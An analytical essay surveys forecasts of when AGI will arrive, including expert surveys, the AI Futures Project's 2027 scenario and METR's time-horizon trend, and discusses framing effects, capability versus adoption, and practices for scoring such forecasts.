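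*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public. In June 2026 the Institute published the panel's forecasts from that spring of when AGI will arrive. Metaculus continuously collects its users' forecasts of when one system will pass a fixed list of tests. The harder of its two lists includes a robotics task.

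The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that wrote a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

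| Who | When asked | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | Even chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI outperforms top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
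| The Institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes the easier list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes the harder list | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

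The Institute's median date for AGI, 2050, makes its experts' forecasts look earlier than they are, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that about an 80 percent chance, so their chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of that, or 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only after 2050.

Most forecast dates for advanced AI have moved earlier. AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found the same direction in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. Language models drafted the review, and researchers checked it.

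Some forecasts have moved later. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 participants from the 2016 survey in 2019, the group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change that size could be due to chance in so small a group. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. In December 2025 its new model (*AI Futures Model*, 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. By April 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August he gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and his five co-authors all expected one in 2027.

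The main reason for the November change was a report from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic thought the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

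Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate a date from recent progress. Most gave 2027, and one based on staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. If the acceleration at Anthropic is actually 1.3 times, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

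### How the wording moves a survey's date

AI Impacts asks about each milestone in two ways, as the 2016 survey did. Respondents name a year for a given probability in the fixed-probabilities framing, and a probability for a given year in the fixed-years framing. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that timelines were 57 percent shorter under the fixed-probabilities framing. At that ratio, a group that would place AGI 40 years away under the fixed-years framing would place it about 17 years away under the fixed-probabilities framing.

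Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which framing leads to more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. The published date therefore depends on an arbitrary choice. A survey that used only one framing could report a date that differs by more than ten years, even if the researchers' views were the same.

The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" matters even more. In 2016, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 45 years, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only within 122 years. In the latest survey, the two forecasts are 56 years apart. These answers are hard to reconcile because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too.

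Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But the survey's definition requires only that such machines "could be built". Respondents may have considered adoption anyway, or they may have thought of difficulties when asked about real jobs that they didn't think of when asked about "tasks".

The 2016 respondents also forecast when particular jobs would be automated, including their own. Depending on where they had studied, they expected AI research to be automated in 80 to 124 years, or roughly 2096 to 2140. The same survey's forecast for machines that outperform people at everything was 2061, although such machines would also have to outperform people at AI research. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the forecast for the researchers' own job will have been about 70 to 110 years too late.

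AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single median. Its suggested summary combines the answers to the two questions and gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This 55-year range represents what the researchers said more fairly than the single year 2042.

### Extending METR's trend

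A trend in measured performance avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how anyone phrases a question. METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done, and rates each task by how long people took. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the system can work unsupervised for 16 hours or do every job that a person finishes in that time.

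If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, a simple formula shows how long it will take to reach a target:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it has to grow 125-fold, or double about seven times, to reach tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours). In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the doubling time at 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated it at 4.5.

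| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Year-long tasks by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 months | July 2028 |
| 4.5 months | About 31 months | October 2028 |
| 7 months, the long-run rate | 49 months | April 2030 |

The method is useful because its assumptions are easy to see and anyone can check its forecasts as new models appear. A forecaster who expects four-month doublings can find out within a year whether they are happening.

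The calculation is much less certain than it looks. Its starting point is already at the limit of what METR could measure. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring the models was becoming harder. Testing year-long tasks properly would mean paying people to spend a year on each one, by which time the models would be out of date.

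The doubling time has also shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecast that extended the long-run trend from the start of 2024 would have predicted dates that were too late.

The target is also a matter of judgement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings). He also requires success on 80 percent of tasks, which takes longer to reach than the 50 percent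 used in the table.

The most serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble ordinary work. A computer can check most of them, and developers can train models intensively on such problems. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

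### Late benchmark forecasts and early AGI

Forecasters badly underestimated AI's scores on mathematics and exams in 2022, so their AGI dates may be too late as well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a version of this argument in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks that people who were surprised by METR's report had made a mistake in their earlier estimates, because the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. Results from the AI Futures Project's model support his view. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November, the figure that Lifland and colleagues then derived from METR's report.

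But forecasters have not kept making the same error. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks. In 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly strong reasons to expect that METR's time horizon might reach eight hours by August, but it did not. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, which is well below METR's estimate and possibly too low.

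Correcting today's forecasts for past errors may also count the same evidence twice. Researchers have moved their date 19 years earlier since 2016, largely after seeing language models improve. Someone who moves the 2042 date earlier because of the surprises of 2022 is adjusting for something the researchers already knew.

The best reply is that benchmark scores measure something different from AGI. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. If models can score this high without being competent employees, forecasters could expect benchmark results years too late and still expect AGI too early.

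This reply weakens the inference but does not refute it. The surprises of 2022 are good evidence that the dates researchers had forecast before then were too late for many specific skills. They don't help much in deciding how far to move a date forecast in 2026.

### Many obstacles and late AGI

The history of grown organs suggests the opposite, that AGI will take longer than its supporters expect, as projects with many obstacles usually do. Naam argues similarly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how people there use AI, he finds that real research is messier than METR's tasks and that models can handle only much shorter pieces of it. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had implied.

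Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes this possibility seriously, although he expects AGI fairly soon. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2034. He sees a 25 percent chance that it will arrive after 2045, partly because some people he respects expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology.

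The strongest objection is that AI can help to remove its own obstacles. A working patch of heart muscle doesn't help a laboratory work out how to supply tissue with blood vessels, but a company that builds a better programming system can use it to build the next one. METR's estimate is some evidence that this is already happening. Developers may also overcome the obstacles at the same time, as they did when language models improved at essays, exams and mathematics together.

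Naam and METR may both be right, because they studied different companies. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published enough detail, while METR's report covered only Anthropic. They also measured different things. Research could speed up overall even if AI can finish only short pieces of it, as long as there are many such pieces and people assemble them.

Judgement about which research to pursue is the obstacle most likely to remain. It is hard to check whether a research direction is promising, and results may take months to appear, so developers can't train AI to choose well the way they train it to code. Slow tests delayed medical products in a similar way. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

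The organ forecasts therefore don't show how many years to add to a predicted AGI date, but they are a reason to distrust any date that rests on a single measure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and thinks some people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome.

### What AI can do and what people use it for

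The third inference, which has the most support, is that forecasters should predict what a technology can do separately from how widely people will use it, because the two kinds of forecast go wrong for different reasons. Sarma and colleagues recommend distinguishing technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and attribute part of the disagreement over AGI to people predicting dates for different stages.

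Alexander follows this approach by separately forecasting the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that this gap lasts less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it lasts less than ten. Adding ten years to his median date of 2034 for the first milestone gives roughly 2044, though medians do not strictly add up. Two people with the same opinion could therefore seem to disagree by ten years if one dated the capability and the other its use.

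Predicting when a technology will first be sold or used is different from predicting when it will be approved or how much it will earn. IBM correctly predicted when Watson's first medical products would go on sale, but not what they would earn. Laura Niklason's lab-grown artery reached patients more than a decade before regulators approved it.

Use does not always come later than people forecast. The forecasters who were about right on AI benchmarks in 2025 misjudged AI's effects on society in both directions. They underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

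Alexander himself raises the main objection. A sufficiently capable AI might organise its own introduction into the economy, and the gap between capability and adoption could almost disappear. Forecasts should allow for a very short gap, but they should still include it, because if a single combined date proves wrong, nobody can tell whether the forecasters misjudged the technology or its adoption.

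### Practices that the record supports

Forecasters should write down exactly what would count as success. RAND's panel moved its date for an intelligent machine after the organisers changed the question, and similar confusion still occurs. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, objected to a result that the Institute had presented as a probability. The figure, 23 percent, was the experts' average estimate of the share of the panel that would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. A person could be certain of that share and still think rapid progress very unlikely. The Institute corrected the report.

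The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher has a similar weakness. It depends on which a company would choose if it could keep only its people or its AI, but a company is unlikely to face that choice or announce its answer. An observable test, such as an AI system completing a specified research project without human help, would be easier to score.

Intermediate milestones let forecasters find mistakes early. IBM's team could track its system's performance as it approached that of human winners, whereas Michael Sefton had few ways to check his forecast of a lab-grown heart within ten years until that time had passed. The AI Futures Project learned within three months that its August model had probably underestimated AI's effect on research, because the model had predicted that effect and not only a final date. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI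 to be distant should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research.

Forecasts should also give separate dates for a first demonstration and for ordinary use. Mark Post's 2013 forecast for cultured meat gave only one date, which was 13 years too late if he meant a first demonstration but is still open if he meant ordinary use. An AGI forecast could be ambiguous in the same way if a company demonstrated a system that was too expensive or unreliable for most employers.

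Asking people who gain nothing from a particular answer helps, although they may know less. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. The staff have seen unreleased models, and many probably own shares in the company. The survey can't show how much of the gap comes from better information and how much from self-interest.

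The companies that promised cultured meat were usually wrong, but IBM's researchers, who also had an interest in success, made the best forecast of the quiz. It would be sensible to give independent people access to a company's evidence, as METR had at Anthropic. METR's access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill, though, and readers who see only the redacted version have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

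Finally, someone has to score the forecasts regularly and publish the results. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and the AI Futures Project's yearly comparison of predictions with results is a useful start. Its forecast for 2027 comes due on January 1, 2028, but it applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development before then. Lifland and colleagues are urging companies to slow development, and if the companies agree, nobody will be able to say whether the date was right.
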